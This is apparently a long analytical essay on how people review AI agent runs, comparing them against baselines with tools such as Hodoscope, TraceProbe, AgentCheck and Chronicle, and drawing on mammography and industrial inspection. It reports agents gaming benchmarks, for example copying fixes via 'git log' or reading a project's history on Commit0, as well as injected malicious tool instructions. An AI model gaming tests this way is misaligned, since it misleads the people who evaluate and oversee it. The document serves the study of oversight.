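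A written specification can serve as a baseline without an earlier run. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at BMW and Amazon Web Services that records an agent's traces and automatically checks them against stated conditions. For the invoices, one condition might be that the agent looks up the purchase order before it pays. Checking against a specification avoids treating the agent's past mistakes as correct, but it misses any requirement the specification's author left out.

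| Baseline | Who judged it good | What a difference means | When it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approved run | The person who approved it | A fault, or another correct way to do the task | When the supplier, the form or outside data change |
| Set of successful runs | Usually an automated test, sometimes a reviewer | No run in the set did this | When new tools or rules create new correct routes |
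| Previous version | Whoever accepted that version for use | The update, or a change in the test conditions, affected the agent | When the tasks change, or the provider alters the model behind it |
| Another model | Usually nobody | The models behave differently, and either may be at fault | When either model or its instructions change |
| Written specification | Its author | The agent broke the rule, or the rule doesn't fit the case | When the policy changes and nobody edits the text |

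### Hodoscope and comparison between groups of runs

All of these baselines except another model require someone to have decided in advance what is good. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) addresses misbehavior that nobody had thought to look for. Its example comes from SWE-bench, a standard set of test tasks in which agents fix bugs in real software. Some agents used `git log`, a command that lists a project's past changes, to find the official fix and copy it. When the researchers showed one such action to the language model Claude Opus 4.6, it described the command as "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after they explained the trick.

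Hodoscope looks for actions that are common in one group of runs and less common in others. The groups might be different models on the same tasks, or one model under different conditions. It works as follows:

1. It splits each run into single actions, such as one command or one edit. A language model summarizes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The summary leaves out file names and other details of the project, so that searching for a function in one project looks like searching for a function in another.
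2. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar summaries getting similar lists. A further program arranges the actions on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together.
3. For each group, Hodoscope estimates how densely the group's actions cover every part of the map. It does this by replacing each point with a small smooth hill and adding the hills up.
4. It subtracts the average density of the other groups. Areas where a group has more than its share appear in red, and the reviewer can click on any point to read the original action.

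If $\hat f_g(p)$ is the density of group $g$ at point $p$, and there are $K$ groups, the difference is

$$\Delta_g(p)=\hat f_g(p)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}\hat f_{g'}(p).$$

Suppose one agent's density at a point is 0.06, and two other agents' densities are 0.01 and 0.03. The other two average 0.02, so the difference is 0.04 and the area appears in red. The calculation is the same for every agent and doesn't require the others to have behaved well.

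Hodoscope can also suggest an order for reading the actions. It starts with the action where the density difference is largest. It then scores each remaining action by multiplying a weight based on the density difference by the distance to the nearest action already chosen, and picks the one with the highest score. Including the distance keeps the reviewer from reading 20 near-copies of the same command.

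The researchers tested the tool on three sets of runs with over 63,000 actions in total. The first set came from Commit0, where agents have to rewrite code that the benchmark's makers removed from a project. The second compared GPT-5's actions on ordinary tasks with its actions on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The third came from SWE-bench, where an outdated setup had let the model iQuest-Coder-V1 see future fixes.

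The table shows how many actions a reviewer would read, on average over ten repetitions, up to and including the first clear case of misbehavior.

| Test case | Share of actions that were clear misbehavior | Hodoscope | Hodoscope without the group comparison | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 4 | 29 |

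Hodoscope reduced the reading needed for a first find by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. But comparing groups made a clear difference only on ImpossibleBench, where results without the comparison varied widely between repetitions. In the other two cases, starting with a model's most frequent actions worked almost as well. Summaries mattered more on SWE-bench, where the first find came after about 31 actions without them.

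The Commit0 problem was new. The makers had removed the code but left the project's history in place, so agents could find and copy the original code. The map showed an unusual cluster of history commands for MiniMax-M2.5. After the researchers reported the problem, the maintainers removed the history and tested the models again. Scores fell from 50.0% to 18.8% for MiniMax-M2.5, from 62.5% to 50.0% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 25.0% to 12.5% for MiniMax-M2.1, from 31.2% to 18.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner, and from 18.8% to 6.2% for Kimi-K2-Thinking.

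All ten scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks. If so, the last four models each lost only two tasks, and an agent's score can change that much by chance between repetitions. The evidence for MiniMax-M2.5 is stronger because it lost five tasks and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds once it had to write the code itself.

It is less clear how much Hodoscope would help an ordinary reviewer. The authors explored the maps themselves and needed under ten minutes and at most 12 actions for each discovery. Two of the three had helped create ImpossibleBench, so they knew what cheating on it looked like. The measurements in the table involved no human reviewers, and a fixed rule decided which actions counted as misbehavior. A reviewer who reached a `git log` command first might have dismissed it as routine, as the language model did.

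The count also leaves out the work of choosing which group to examine. For Commit0, that group was MiniMax-M2.5, one of 15 models. A reviewer who didn't know where to begin might have to read the first suggested action for many of the other models.

Time to a first find is a sensible measure when one example exposes a flaw that affects many runs, as in Commit0. It is a poor measure of the share of problems a reviewer would find. Among the first 20 actions that Hodoscope suggested, an average of 5.6 counted as misbehavior under the rules on Commit0, 1.2 on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench. Among 20 random actions, the figures were 3.3, 0.2 and 0.7. The rules were strict and may have missed some cases, but most of what the reviewer reads will probably still be harmless.

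A company can turn what it finds into instructions for an automated judge, but this can make the judge worse. The researchers added six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench to the instructions of four language models used as judges. The two weakest judges improved. With false alarms held at 5% of honest runs, the share of cheating caught by the strongest judge fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made it focus on particular tricks.

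The invoice company could use Hodoscope to compare this month's runs with last month's, or one office's with another's. The SWE-bench analysis covered 11,855 actions and cost about $35, so a week of 1,000 runs with 12 steps each might cost about the same. The map could show that the agent had started skipping the check that goods arrived, but it probably wouldn't show a single payment to a fraudster, because one action doesn't form a cluster. The summaries would also leave out the account number, so the payment would look like any other.

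### Reading mammograms with earlier images

Hodoscope didn't test whether a reference helps people review better. The closest evidence comes from radiologists who read mammograms with or without the same woman's earlier images. An earlier image resembles a single approved run because it shows the same breast, usually at a time when a radiologist judged it normal.

*Does the availability of prior mammograms improve radiologists' observer performance?* (Akwo, Trieu and Lewis, 2023) reviews 15 studies and concludes that earlier mammograms reduce false alarms and recalls for further tests but don't affect how many cancers radiologists find. Average specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) was 87.5% with earlier mammograms and 80.5% without. Radiologists found 73.3% of cancers with them and 75.8% without.

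Two experiments in the review follow this pattern closely. In one by Sumkin and colleagues, 12 radiologists passed 72% of healthy cases with earlier images and 63% without. They found 71% of the cancers with earlier images and 73% without. In a smaller experiment by Kim and colleagues, the share of healthy cases passed was 94% with earlier images and 86% without, and the share of cancers found was 69% either way.

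The largest study of real screening looks less favorable. *Effect of observing change from comparison mammograms on performance of screening mammography* (2011), by Yankaskas and colleagues, covers 1,157,980 mammograms from 435,183 women.

| | Recalled | Cancers found by screening | Healthy women passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier image | 14.9% | 87.4% | 85.7% |
| Earlier image available | 6.9% | 78.9% | 93.5% |
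| Available, and radiologist noted a change | 41.4% | 96.6% | 60.4% |
| Available, and radiologist noted no change | 2.0% | 43.5% | 98.1% |

In signal detection terms, radiologists' ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue (d′) was almost the same without earlier images (about 2.2) as with them (2.3). The criterion, which measures how much evidence they required before recalling a woman, rose from about 0 to 0.4 with earlier images. On these figures, the baseline mainly made radiologists more reluctant to recall women.

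However, the two groups of women differed. Many women without an earlier image are having their first mammogram, which can find cancers that have grown unnoticed for years. This helps explain why screening found 7.1 cancers per 1,000 women without earlier images and 3.7 per 1,000 women with them. *The Effects of Prior Mammography Screening* reports a similar gap in Taiwan, with 7.4 cancers per 1,000 at first visits and 4.9 at later ones.

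Differences between the women can also have the opposite effect, making earlier images look more helpful than they are. *Subsequent mammography reduces recall and increases breast cancer detection*, which covers 19,377 mammograms, found more cancer at later visits. But 74% of the women at their first visit were in their forties, compared with 28% of those returning, and breast cancer becomes more common with age. Such comparisons are better evidence about who comes to screening than about whether an earlier image helps a radiologist find cancer.

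Still, screening found fewer than half of the cancers in women with no noted change. This must be partly because a cancer that hasn't visibly changed is hard to see. But a radiologist who notices no difference may also stop looking, as laboratory volunteers did when software left an image unmarked.

In *The Impact of Prior Mammograms on the Diagnostic Performance of Radiologists*, Trieu, Borecky and colleagues (2023) analyzed the readings of 612 radiologists on 540 test cases. Radiologists found 80.3% of cancers in cases without earlier images, 78.5% when the earlier image came from another manufacturer's machine, and 71.2% when it came from the same manufacturer's. The share of healthy cases they correctly identified rose across the same three groups, from 74.9% to 77.1% to 78.7%. The groups contained different women, so the cancers may have been easier to see in some groups than in others.

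This happens because readers tend to repeat the conclusion of an earlier examination. If the previous image was normal, they may overestimate the chance that the new one is normal too, and miss a small abnormality. Trieu and colleagues therefore suggest that radiologists form an impression of the new image before opening the old one. The invoice reviewer could likewise look at the unmarked payment before opening last month's run.

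Several earlier images may make a better baseline than one. According to The ASCO Post's *Mammography Outcomes Improve When Physicians Compare Prior Screenings*, Hayward and colleagues studied 46,288 mammograms and found that radiologists recalled 16.6% of women with no earlier image, 7.8% with one and 6.3% with two or more. Radiologists with several images also found 2.3 more cancers per 1,000 examinations than those with only one, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Comparing Previous Mammograms and Recall Rates*. A slow-growing cancer's change may be hard to see against last year's image but clear against one from four years ago. However, the study was retrospective, and women with a longer history of screening may differ in other ways.

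For agent review, the most likely benefit of a baseline is that reviewers dismiss false flags faster and more reliably. When 50 of the week's 59 flags are false, cutting the time for each false flag from 15 minutes to 5 through comparison with earlier payments would save the reviewer more than eight hours, enough to read 33 more runs.

### Standards and instructions in industrial inspection

Factory inspectors also compare items with references, such as a sample part or a template laid over the product. See, Drury and colleagues report in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* that error rates in complex inspection are still typically 20% to 30%. They list standards and overlays among the factors that influence performance but don't say how much either one helps.

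The evidence on written instructions is better. In *The impact of instructions on aircraft visual inspection performance* (2003), 42 professional inspectors examined six areas of a Boeing 737, using instructions that differed in how many specific checks they required. Inspectors given more of these checks found a larger share of a selected set of cracks. They seem to have done better overall, not only on the defects the instructions named. That is encouraging for specifications, since a list of checks could easily have narrowed the inspectors' attention. Unlike a highlight, a list also directs the inspector to the same places whether or not anything is wrong there.

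Code reviewers nearly always work from a comparison with the previous version, so it is hard to measure how much the comparison helps. A change can also break a line that nobody touched, and the comparison will not mark that line. This may be why OpenAI's automated reviewer did better with the whole project than with the changed lines alone.

### When the baseline contains the same fault

The third premise in the argument for directing attention was that there are good runs to compare against, so that differences are informative. This is plausible for the invoice company's routine work, since most suppliers bill every month and the earlier payments are on file. The premise fails when the earlier payments contain the same error, such as a tax rate that the agent has always got wrong. The comparison then makes the reviewer more confident in the incorrect payment than they would be without it.

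The same problem weakens comparisons between models. At least four of the other 14 models in the Commit0 comparison also lost points when the maintainers removed the history. If those four had used the trick as often as MiniMax-M2.5, the density difference at that point on the map would have been 29% smaller than if no other model had used it. If all 14 had used it that often, the difference would have been zero. Models from different companies are a better safeguard than versions of one model, but they can all exploit the same flaw in a task.

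Automated tests are a common source of contaminated baselines because they usually check only the result, which an agent may reach by luck or by cheating. *AgentLens* calls this the "lucky pass" problem. Human labels can also be wrong. In the expert recheck of 30 supposedly successful runs described earlier, 8 had failed. If that rate applied generally, a baseline of five such runs would have a 79% chance of containing at least one failure.

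Suppose the invoice company builds its baseline from 100 past runs that nobody has read closely. If 1% of runs are faulty, the set has a 63% chance of containing at least one fault. A detector that flags only unfamiliar steps would then treat that fault as normal. The company could count a step as familiar only if it appears in at least two or three runs. This would keep out most one-time faults, but it would also flag more of the rare, correct routes and would still let in a fault that occurs every week.

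Approval also doesn't mean that someone examined the run. Users of Claude Code approve 93% of its requests, and some of those approvals may be nearly automatic. If a company adds every approved run to its baseline, careless approvals will make later faults harder to see. It should use only runs that someone has read closely, and record who read them and when. Combining baselines that are likely to fail for different reasons also helps. For example, a rule that states the tax rate would expose the agent's mistake on the first invoice, provided the rule's author got the rate right.

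### Better methods and unfamiliar tasks

Comparing runs to a baseline can also penalize improvements. If an updated agent starts confirming each new account number with the supplier, every such run will differ from the baseline. The golden-trajectory tests would flag the extra tool, and perhaps the extra cost, but they would not flag an unusually low cost. That should prompt a review too, because it can be a sign of cheating. MiniMax-M2.5 took about a quarter as long on Commit0 when it could copy the answers, so a test that flags only excessive cost would have favored the cheating.

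When runs use a better method than the baseline does, the company should review that method once. It can group the runs that contain the new step, have the reviewer read a few closely, and add the method to the baseline as another accepted route. Otherwise the reviewer will see the same harmless difference every week and learn to ignore it. The approval should cover only the new step, because a run that confirms the account number may still contain the wrong amount.

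Some tasks have no precedent. For example, a company may be paying a foreign tax authority for the first time, and the most similar earlier run may be a payment to an ordinary supplier. Almost everything will differ between the two runs, so the reviewer will learn little from the differences. The reviewer can still compare parts of the run, such as how the agent looked up the account or recorded the payment, since those steps occur in other tasks. For the rest, the reviewer needs a written specification or an independent check of the facts instead of a baseline.

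The radiologists recalled about twice as many women when they had no earlier image, which is reasonable when there is less evidence that an odd feature is normal. This suggests that reviewers should also flag more oddities when they have no comparable run. The review screen should therefore make it obvious that no such run exists, because a poor match displayed as a good one could give the reviewer false confidence. The company should also expect to spend more than the usual 15 minutes on the first run of a new task.

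### Drift

If each approved run becomes the reference for the next, small changes can add up to a large one without any run looking unusual. Suppose a supplier raises its price by 2% every month, and the software flags any invoice more than 5% above the last approved one. After two years the price is 61% higher, and the software has flagged nothing. If it had compared each invoice with the first one, it would have flagged the third increase.

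An agent can decline gradually over successive versions, even if each update passes review. Suppose a company compares each update with the previous version and accepts any drop in success rate of less than ten points. Five updates that each lower the rate by three points would all pass, and the agent would fall from 93% to 78%.

People's standards also drift. *Search strategies in human visual inspection* describes earlier field studies in aerospace factories, where inspectors gradually adapted the methods they learned in training and developed their own, especially for ambiguous defects. An invoice reviewer may similarly start accepting invoices without a delivery note because the last few such payments turned out fine. Once those approvals enter the baseline, a missing note no longer counts as a difference.

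The company can guard against this by keeping a fixed reference alongside the recent one. Last month's run is better for spotting a sudden change, such as a new account number, while a run from two years ago shows how much prices and procedures have changed. The fixed reference will become outdated as prices rise for good reasons, so someone has to replace it occasionally. They should first compare the old reference with the proposed new one and explain each difference, because any fault in the new reference will look normal in every later comparison.

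## How two runs are aligned and their differences shown

To compare a new run with a good earlier one, software has to work out which steps in the two runs correspond. Programmers usually compare two versions of a file with a "diff", a program that finds the lines the versions don't share. This works for code because the lines nobody edited stay identical, but two runs of an agent share very few identical lines.

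A plain text comparison of the agent's March and April runs would mark nearly every line, and an altered account number would be one mark among hundreds. The agent might write "I'll match this to the purchase order" in March and "Checking the order for this invoice" in April. It might look up the supplier before the order one month and after it the next, or repeat a lookup because the database was slow. Dates, invoice numbers and exchange rates change even when the agent does the same work.

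### Aligning the steps

A more useful comparison has four stages:

1. Reduce each step to a type and its key arguments. A payment becomes "pay", with the supplier, the amount and the account number. The agent's stated reasons and the raw output stay in the trace, where the reviewer can open them.
2. Align the two lists of steps at the lowest total cost. The software charges for every step it has to add, remove or replace to turn one list into the other.
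3. Discard the differences that someone has declared harmless, such as a repeated lookup.
4. Rank the rest by how much damage they could do.

The invoice number differs every time, so the software should ignore it. It should compare account numbers, but only after aligning the runs. If it required account numbers to match during alignment, a payment to a new account would appear as one payment removed and another added, and the reviewer would have to notice that the two belong together.

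For the alignment, let $D_{i,j}$ be the lowest cost of turning the first $i$ steps of the reference into the first $j$ steps of the new run. Adding or removing a step costs 1. Pairing step $i$ with step $j$ costs $s_{i,j}$, which is 0 if they have the same type and otherwise the price of a replacement. Then

$$D_{i,j}=\min\{\,D_{i-1,j}+1,\;\; D_{i,j-1}+1,\;\; D_{i-1,j-1}+s_{i,j}\,\},$$

with $D_{i,0}=i$ and $D_{0,j}=j$. The software fills in a table of these costs and then traces back the choices that led to the lowest total. Two runs of 200 steps need about 40,000 entries, which is very little work for a computer.

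Suppose the reference run opens the invoice, looks up the supplier, matches the order, checks the bank details and pays. The new run opens the invoice, looks up the supplier, changes the bank details, matches the order and pays. If every edit counts equally, two alignments tie at two edits each.

| Reference run | New run, with one addition and one removal | New run, with two replacements |
|---|---|---|
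| Open invoice | Open invoice | Open invoice |
| Look up supplier | Look up supplier | Look up supplier |
| – | Change bank details | – |
| Match order | Match order | Change bank details |
| Check bank details | – | Match order |
| Pay | Pay | Pay |

With two replacements, the software would report that the agent changed the bank details instead of matching the order, and matched the order instead of checking the bank details. This is misleading, because the agent did match the order. The alignment with one addition and one removal is more useful because it shows that the agent added a step that changed the bank details and skipped the check.

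Counting a replacement as two edits breaks the tie, because the misleading alignment then totals 4. A replacement now counts the same as a removal plus an addition, so pairing unrelated steps doesn't lower the total. The lowest possible total is $n+m-2L$, where $n$ and $m$ are the lengths of the runs and $L$ is the length of their longest common subsequence, the longest list of steps that occur in the same order in both. Here $L$ is 4, so the lowest total is 5 + 5 − 8 = 2. The software can then compare the arguments of the matched steps, which may reveal a third difference, that the agent paid a new account.

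The alignment should use neutral penalties for edits, with the danger of each difference weighed afterwards. Setting higher penalties for dangerous edits can backfire. If removing a bank check carried a penalty of 10, the useful alignment would total 11 and the misleading one still only 4, so the software would choose the version that hides the missing check.

This method also cannot represent a step that moved. If the agent checks the bank details before matching the order instead of after, the software may report that the agent dropped the check in one place and added it in another. The software can avoid this false alarm by combining a removal and an addition of the same step into a move. Moving the check is harmless only if it still comes before the payment.

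Runs are also harder to align when an agent does several things at once. Anand, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Multi-Dimensional Distributed Trace Comparison with Contrast*, study traces of requests that pass through many computers. They note that flattening such a trace into one list often loses the information about what happened in parallel. An agent's two helpers might finish in a different order on each run, and a flattened list would show this as a change in the agent's behavior.

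### Which differences matter

Many differences between two runs remain after the software has stripped out the wording. In *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 49 programming tasks. In each pair, the agent had a "skill" (a short document of instructions) in one run but not the other. Their software sorted the actions into five types and divided each run into phases, such as writing code and testing it. It aligned the phases and then paired actions for which the agent had given similarly worded reasons.

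The software found 696 differences, about 14 per task, yet the average share of tests passed rose by only 0.3 percentage points. Some helpful and harmful changes may have canceled out, and the tests examined only the finished code. The skill also caused some of the differences, so two ordinary runs might differ less. Even so, a reviewer who investigated every difference would spend most of their time on differences that didn't affect the result.

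On the only task where the skill lowered the score, the agent stopped too early, and its run matched none of the patterns that Zhou and colleagues had defined as harmful. The important difference between two runs can be missing from a list of harmful patterns or hidden by a list of harmless ones.

*SWE-Trail* (2026) uses a language model to compare a successful and a failed run of a coding agent. The model is told to ignore updates to the agent's task list, harmless reordering, equivalent reads and rewording. A difference counts if it alters something such as the agent's working hypothesis, the meaning of an edit, or the decision to stop. The model is also allowed to answer that it found no meaningful difference, which should make it less likely to invent one.

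A company's own list of differences to ignore has to be more specific. It can include a repeated lookup, which is harmless, but not a repeated payment, which is a fault the invoice company wants to catch. Reading the supplier's record from a backup database may be equivalent to reading the main one, or it may return an old account number. Any rule for discarding differences can hide a fault, so the screen should show how many differences it left out and let the reviewer open them.

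The interface can rank the remaining differences by expected loss. If a new account has a 2% chance of being fraudulent and the payment is $8,000, the expected loss is $160. A missing delivery note with a 10% chance of hiding a $200 shortage has an expected loss of $20, so the new account should come first even though it is less likely to be a fault. These probabilities would have to come from past cases, and a company with few known faults can only guess at them.

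### Why golden sequences break

The golden-trajectory tests described earlier compare a run's steps with a fixed list, called a golden sequence. These tests need few resources and produce clear results, but they reject correct runs that use a different sequence of steps.

Suppose the invoice agent may look up the supplier, match the order and check the bank details in any sequence before it pays. Six sequences are correct, but a test that compares runs to one golden sequence accepts only that one. If the agent used all six equally often, the test would reject 825 of the 990 good runs each week.

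Measuring the distance from the golden sequence instead of requiring an exact match only partly solves the problem. In an example from *CostBench* (2025), the best plan uses two tools and the agent uses three different ones. The exact-match score is zero and the distance is three edits, although every call was valid and the agent's plan was just more expensive. That penalty makes sense in a benchmark about cost, but a reviewer who saw only the distance couldn't tell whether the plan was dangerous or just expensive.

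The order of correct steps can affect a run's score. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) collected correct, efficient runs that differed only in the order of their tool calls. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the evaluator, an older scoring method gave these runs an average of 77 with a standard deviation of 10. The paper's proposed method checks for information the agent gathered but didn't need, regardless of order, and gave them an average of 99 with a standard deviation of about 1.

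According to *DynSTEER* (2026), most existing methods for evaluating runs still rely on a single reference path. One alternative is an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. *DetourBench* (2026) describes CORE, which builds an automaton for each task from acceptable paths that people have verified. For the invoices, the automaton could have eight states, one for each combination of finished checks, and allow payment only once all three checks are finished. It would accept all six orders and could also allow repeated lookups. But somebody has to write and maintain it, and it will reject any correct route they didn't think of.

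It takes less work to leave the decision to a language model. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) gives an AI judge the reference run as "a reference solution, not as the only valid solution" and asks for a score from 0 to 10. The judge should then reject fewer valid alternatives, but it may also accept a run that skips a check, treating the omission as just another way of doing the task.

### TraceProbe's comparison of coding runs

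*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes TraceProbe, which aligns runs by their longest common subsequence, the method that resolved the tie in the invoice example. TraceProbe sorts every action into one of nine types, such as reading a file, searching or running a command. It also records each action's target and its effect, for example whether an edit survived to the end of the run. Two actions match only if their types, targets and effects are compatible. The matching is lenient for reads and searches outside the files that the task requires, so that ordinary exploration doesn't produce too many differences.

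The researchers applied it to 2,500 runs on 500 SWE-bench tasks, using five combinations of coding program (Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode) and AI model. In one pair of runs, both agents fixed the same bug, but one took 10 steps and the other 49. An alignment of those two runs contains at least 39 added steps, none of which is evidence of failure.

TraceProbe groups neighboring differences and checks whether the two runs diverged in which files they chose, in how stable their edits were (such as repeated rewriting), or in how they completed the work. Shu and colleagues used it to compare failed runs with successful runs of the same task and, separately, to compare two programs running the same model. The table combines both analyses and gives the share of comparisons in which the run diverged from its reference.

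| What differed | GPT-5.4, failed runs | GPT-5.4, all compared runs | Opus 4.6, failed runs | Opus 4.6, all compared runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of files | 95.0% | 93.0% | 38.5% | 18.6% |
| Stability of edits | 37.6% | 31.4% | 15.4% | 13.2% |
| Completion of the work | 57.4% | 47.0% | 38.5% | 13.6% |

Nearly every GPT-5.4 run differs from its reference in its choice of files, so that difference is almost no help in predicting failure. For Opus 4.6, a difference in how the agent completed the work was almost three times as common in failed runs as overall. This comparison is rough because the two analyses selected their runs differently. If the same ratio held for the invoices, such a difference would raise the chance of a fault from 1% to about 3%. That could help rank runs, but it isn't enough to justify refusing a payment.

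Runs can also be compared more finely, by which function (a named block of code) the agent worked on. When a failed run diverged from the successful one at this level, it typically did so about 20 steps before the end, so a person watching live might have time to step in. Shu and colleagues point out, however, that the difference doesn't prove why the run failed.

The results also depend on which good run serves as the reference. When the researchers switched to the successful run with the fewest steps, the verdict changed in 0.7% of comparisons for file choice, 8.7% for completion and 22.1% for edits. The small change for file choice is only partly reassuring, since 93% of these runs departed from the reference in any case. A company could compare each new run with several good ones and show only the differences that appear every time. The researchers have not yet tested whether any of this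 helps people who review runs.

### Diagnosis with and without a successful run

In *AgentFixer*, Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) tested whether a successful run helps to explain a failed one. They ran an IBM agent on 24 office and personal tasks with three AI models. On 13 tasks, at least one model succeeded and at least one failed, which gave 26 pairs of runs. GPT-4o then diagnosed each failure twice, once from the failed run alone and once from both runs.

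The researchers judged the diagnosis from both runs better than the one from the failed run alone in 12 pairs and about equally good in the other 14. In one task, the agent had to find out whether anyone had answered a customer's question about a T-shirt fading in the wash. From the failed run alone, GPT-4o concluded that the planning component had produced no output. When it was also given the successful run, GPT-4o found that the agent had looked at product reviews instead of replies to the question.

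This evidence is encouraging but limited. The 26 pairs come from only 13 tasks, and the researchers, who built both tools, compared the explanations by manual inspection. GPT-4o was also told which run had failed. An invoice reviewer doesn't know whether a run has failed, and usually has last month's payment to compare it with instead of a correct run of the same task. A comparison that explains known failures well might still cause many false alarms on correct runs.

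Knowing the outcome can also make an ordinary step look like a mistake. *SWE-Trail* guards against this with a second stage. After finding the point where two runs diverge, it shows a model only what happened before that point and each run's next action, labeling the runs A and B and hiding which one succeeded. A company could take the same precaution when it studies past incidents to decide which differences to highlight.

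### Replaying a run with one change

Two ordinary runs differ for many reasons at once. Replay avoids this by recording the responses an agent received and feeding them back, so a developer can change one thing and hold the rest fixed.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) uses replay to test how agents handle faulty tools. It records a clean run, then runs the agent again with the same tool responses except for one, which it replaces with a fault such as a timeout, an out-of-date value or a hidden malicious instruction. The screen shows the two runs side by side and marks where they first differ. Once the agent departs from the recorded path, its tool calls go to the real tools, so outside data can again affect the rest of the run.

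Five agent configurations faced 120 such scenarios and handled between 77 and 105 correctly. They did worst when the tool returned bad data without an error message. For example, when the researchers replaced India's current population with the 2011 census figure, three of the five reported the old number as current. An invoice agent that receives an old account number could fail the same way, and its steps would match those of a good run. The reviewer would see the problem only if the comparison included the values the tool returned.

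A developer can also apply a fix and rerun the same fault. For the weakest agent, automatically retrying failed calls raised success on timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10 but did not help with out-of-date data. Two people checked the automated labels for how agents responded to faults. Mazumder and Lia did not test whether the side-by-side screen helps anyone find a fault.

*Chronicle* replays real incidents to test changes to the software around the model. It records the inputs and outputs each time the agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. The developer then chooses which of these calls return their recorded outputs and which run live with new code. For example, if an agent paid an account that an attacker had substituted, the developer can replay the agent's original decision and run only the payment tool live, with a new account check. The test passes if the check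 blocks the payment. Because the payment tool really runs during the test, it has to be connected to a practice system.

The researchers built six incidents, including an invoice that the agent paid in the wrong currency, and made 192 small changes to the code meant to prevent them. The replay tests caught 51. Tests that took every answer from the recording caught none, because the changed code never ran. Of the 141 changes that the replay tests missed, 110 made no difference to the recorded case and 31 affected only details that the tests ignored. None of the 141 let the original harmful action through.

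These results show that the mechanism works, but not how well it would work in practice. The incidents were short, the models gave fixed, simulated responses, and each recording covers only one case. An account check that blocks last year's fraudulent payment may fail on a different one. *Chronicle* detects when a replayed call happens more or fewer times than in the recording, but not when the calls only change order. A run in which the agent pays before checking the account could have the same counts as one in which it checks first. Aligning the runs would expose that difference, so the two methods complement each other.

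### Displaying the differences

After aligning the runs, the software can show the result in several ways. The table shows four of them for the invoice run in which the agent changed the bank details and skipped the check.

| Display | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | Two lists of five steps, with matching steps level | Any difference the screen doesn't mark, especially in long runs |
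| Merged list | Six lines, with the added change and the missing check marked | How each run read as a whole, if many steps changed |
| First point of divergence | The change of bank details at the third step | The missing check further down |
| End-state difference | The supplier's new account number and the payment to it | The missing check, and any action that left no record |

An end-state difference compares the records after the run with those before it, or with those left by a good run. It is short even if the run is long. In the simulated software company described earlier, where an agent renamed its own account and then waited for 81 turns, this display would show the new name in one line. It would not show that an agent had read a password and sent it to an outside address.

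The first point where the two runs differ gives the reviewer a place to start, provided the software has already discarded harmless differences. Otherwise the first difference will often be a reordered lookup, and a reviewer who finds that it is harmless may stop reviewing, as people sometimes do after checking a highlight.

Researchers have tested some of these displays, but mostly on material other than runs. In *The effect of animation, dual view, difference layers, and relative re-layout*, Zaman, Kalra and Stuerzlinger (2011) had people compare pairs of diagrams and concluded that simply placing the two side by side is a poor design. Participants particularly liked a side-by-side view with the differences marked, though the display people prefer isn't always the one they use most accurately. In another experiment, 26 people, including developers of large computer systems, compared side-by-side,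 merged and animated displays of system traces. Each display had advantages for particular problems.

For end-state differences, the closest test with people is *Rasoi* (2026), which draws diagrams of how a coding agent's edits changed a program's structure. Experienced developers who tried it wanted detail that matched their question, not just more of it. Similarly, an invoice reviewer might want only the account history when the account is new, and only the order when the amount is odd.

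Four other studies gave people a better view of individual agent runs, but none gave them a known-good run and asked them to find a fault by comparison. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered questions about what an agent had done and where it went wrong. The researchers conclude that people answered more accurately and quickly with a visual display than with the agent's ordinary log. *Atlas* (2026) tested a viewer for long research runs with 14 people, *AgentGUI* (2026) tested a viewer with eight, and *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) tested one with five.

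A display by Anand and colleagues compares one unusual request with many normal ones. It shades where normal requests usually are at each moment and draws the unusual request over the shading in red. When the researchers slowed down a hotel search service, the red line left the shaded area at that service. Comparing a request with many others avoids a weakness of comparing only two runs, where a difference may be ordinary variation. Like TraceProbe's alignments and AgentCheck's marking of divergence, the display has been tested only on logs.

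For the invoice company, I would first try a merged list with a count from earlier good runs beside each difference. A line such as "bank details not checked; 198 of 200 earlier runs checked them" shows the reviewer what changed and gives a reason to take it seriously. If only 90 of the 200 had checked them, the missing step would point to a problem with the baseline.

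## What a reviewer needs to see to judge a run

A comparison with earlier runs can show the reviewer that the agent skipped a bank check, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the payment is wrong. The screen's designers have to choose how much of the trace to show, whether to emphasize the agent's steps or its result, and whether to present the agent's claims or the evidence for them.

Few people will read a full trace of 200 steps for every invoice, even though it leaves little out. A summary takes a minute to read, but its writer, often the agent itself, decides what to leave out.

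The outcome of a run is its result, and the process is how the agent reached it. An invoice run has the right outcome if the correct supplier received the correct amount. It has the right process if the agent matched the invoice to the order, checked the bank details and stayed within its permissions.

An agent can claim "I checked the bank details" without having done the lookup. The evidence for the claim is the record of the lookup and what the lookup returned.

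### Good outcomes from bad processes

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* scores process and outcome separately. The process score is the share of available points that the agent earns on a list of criteria. The outcome is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If a shopping agent finds the right product but the website requires a login the agent doesn't have, it can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome.

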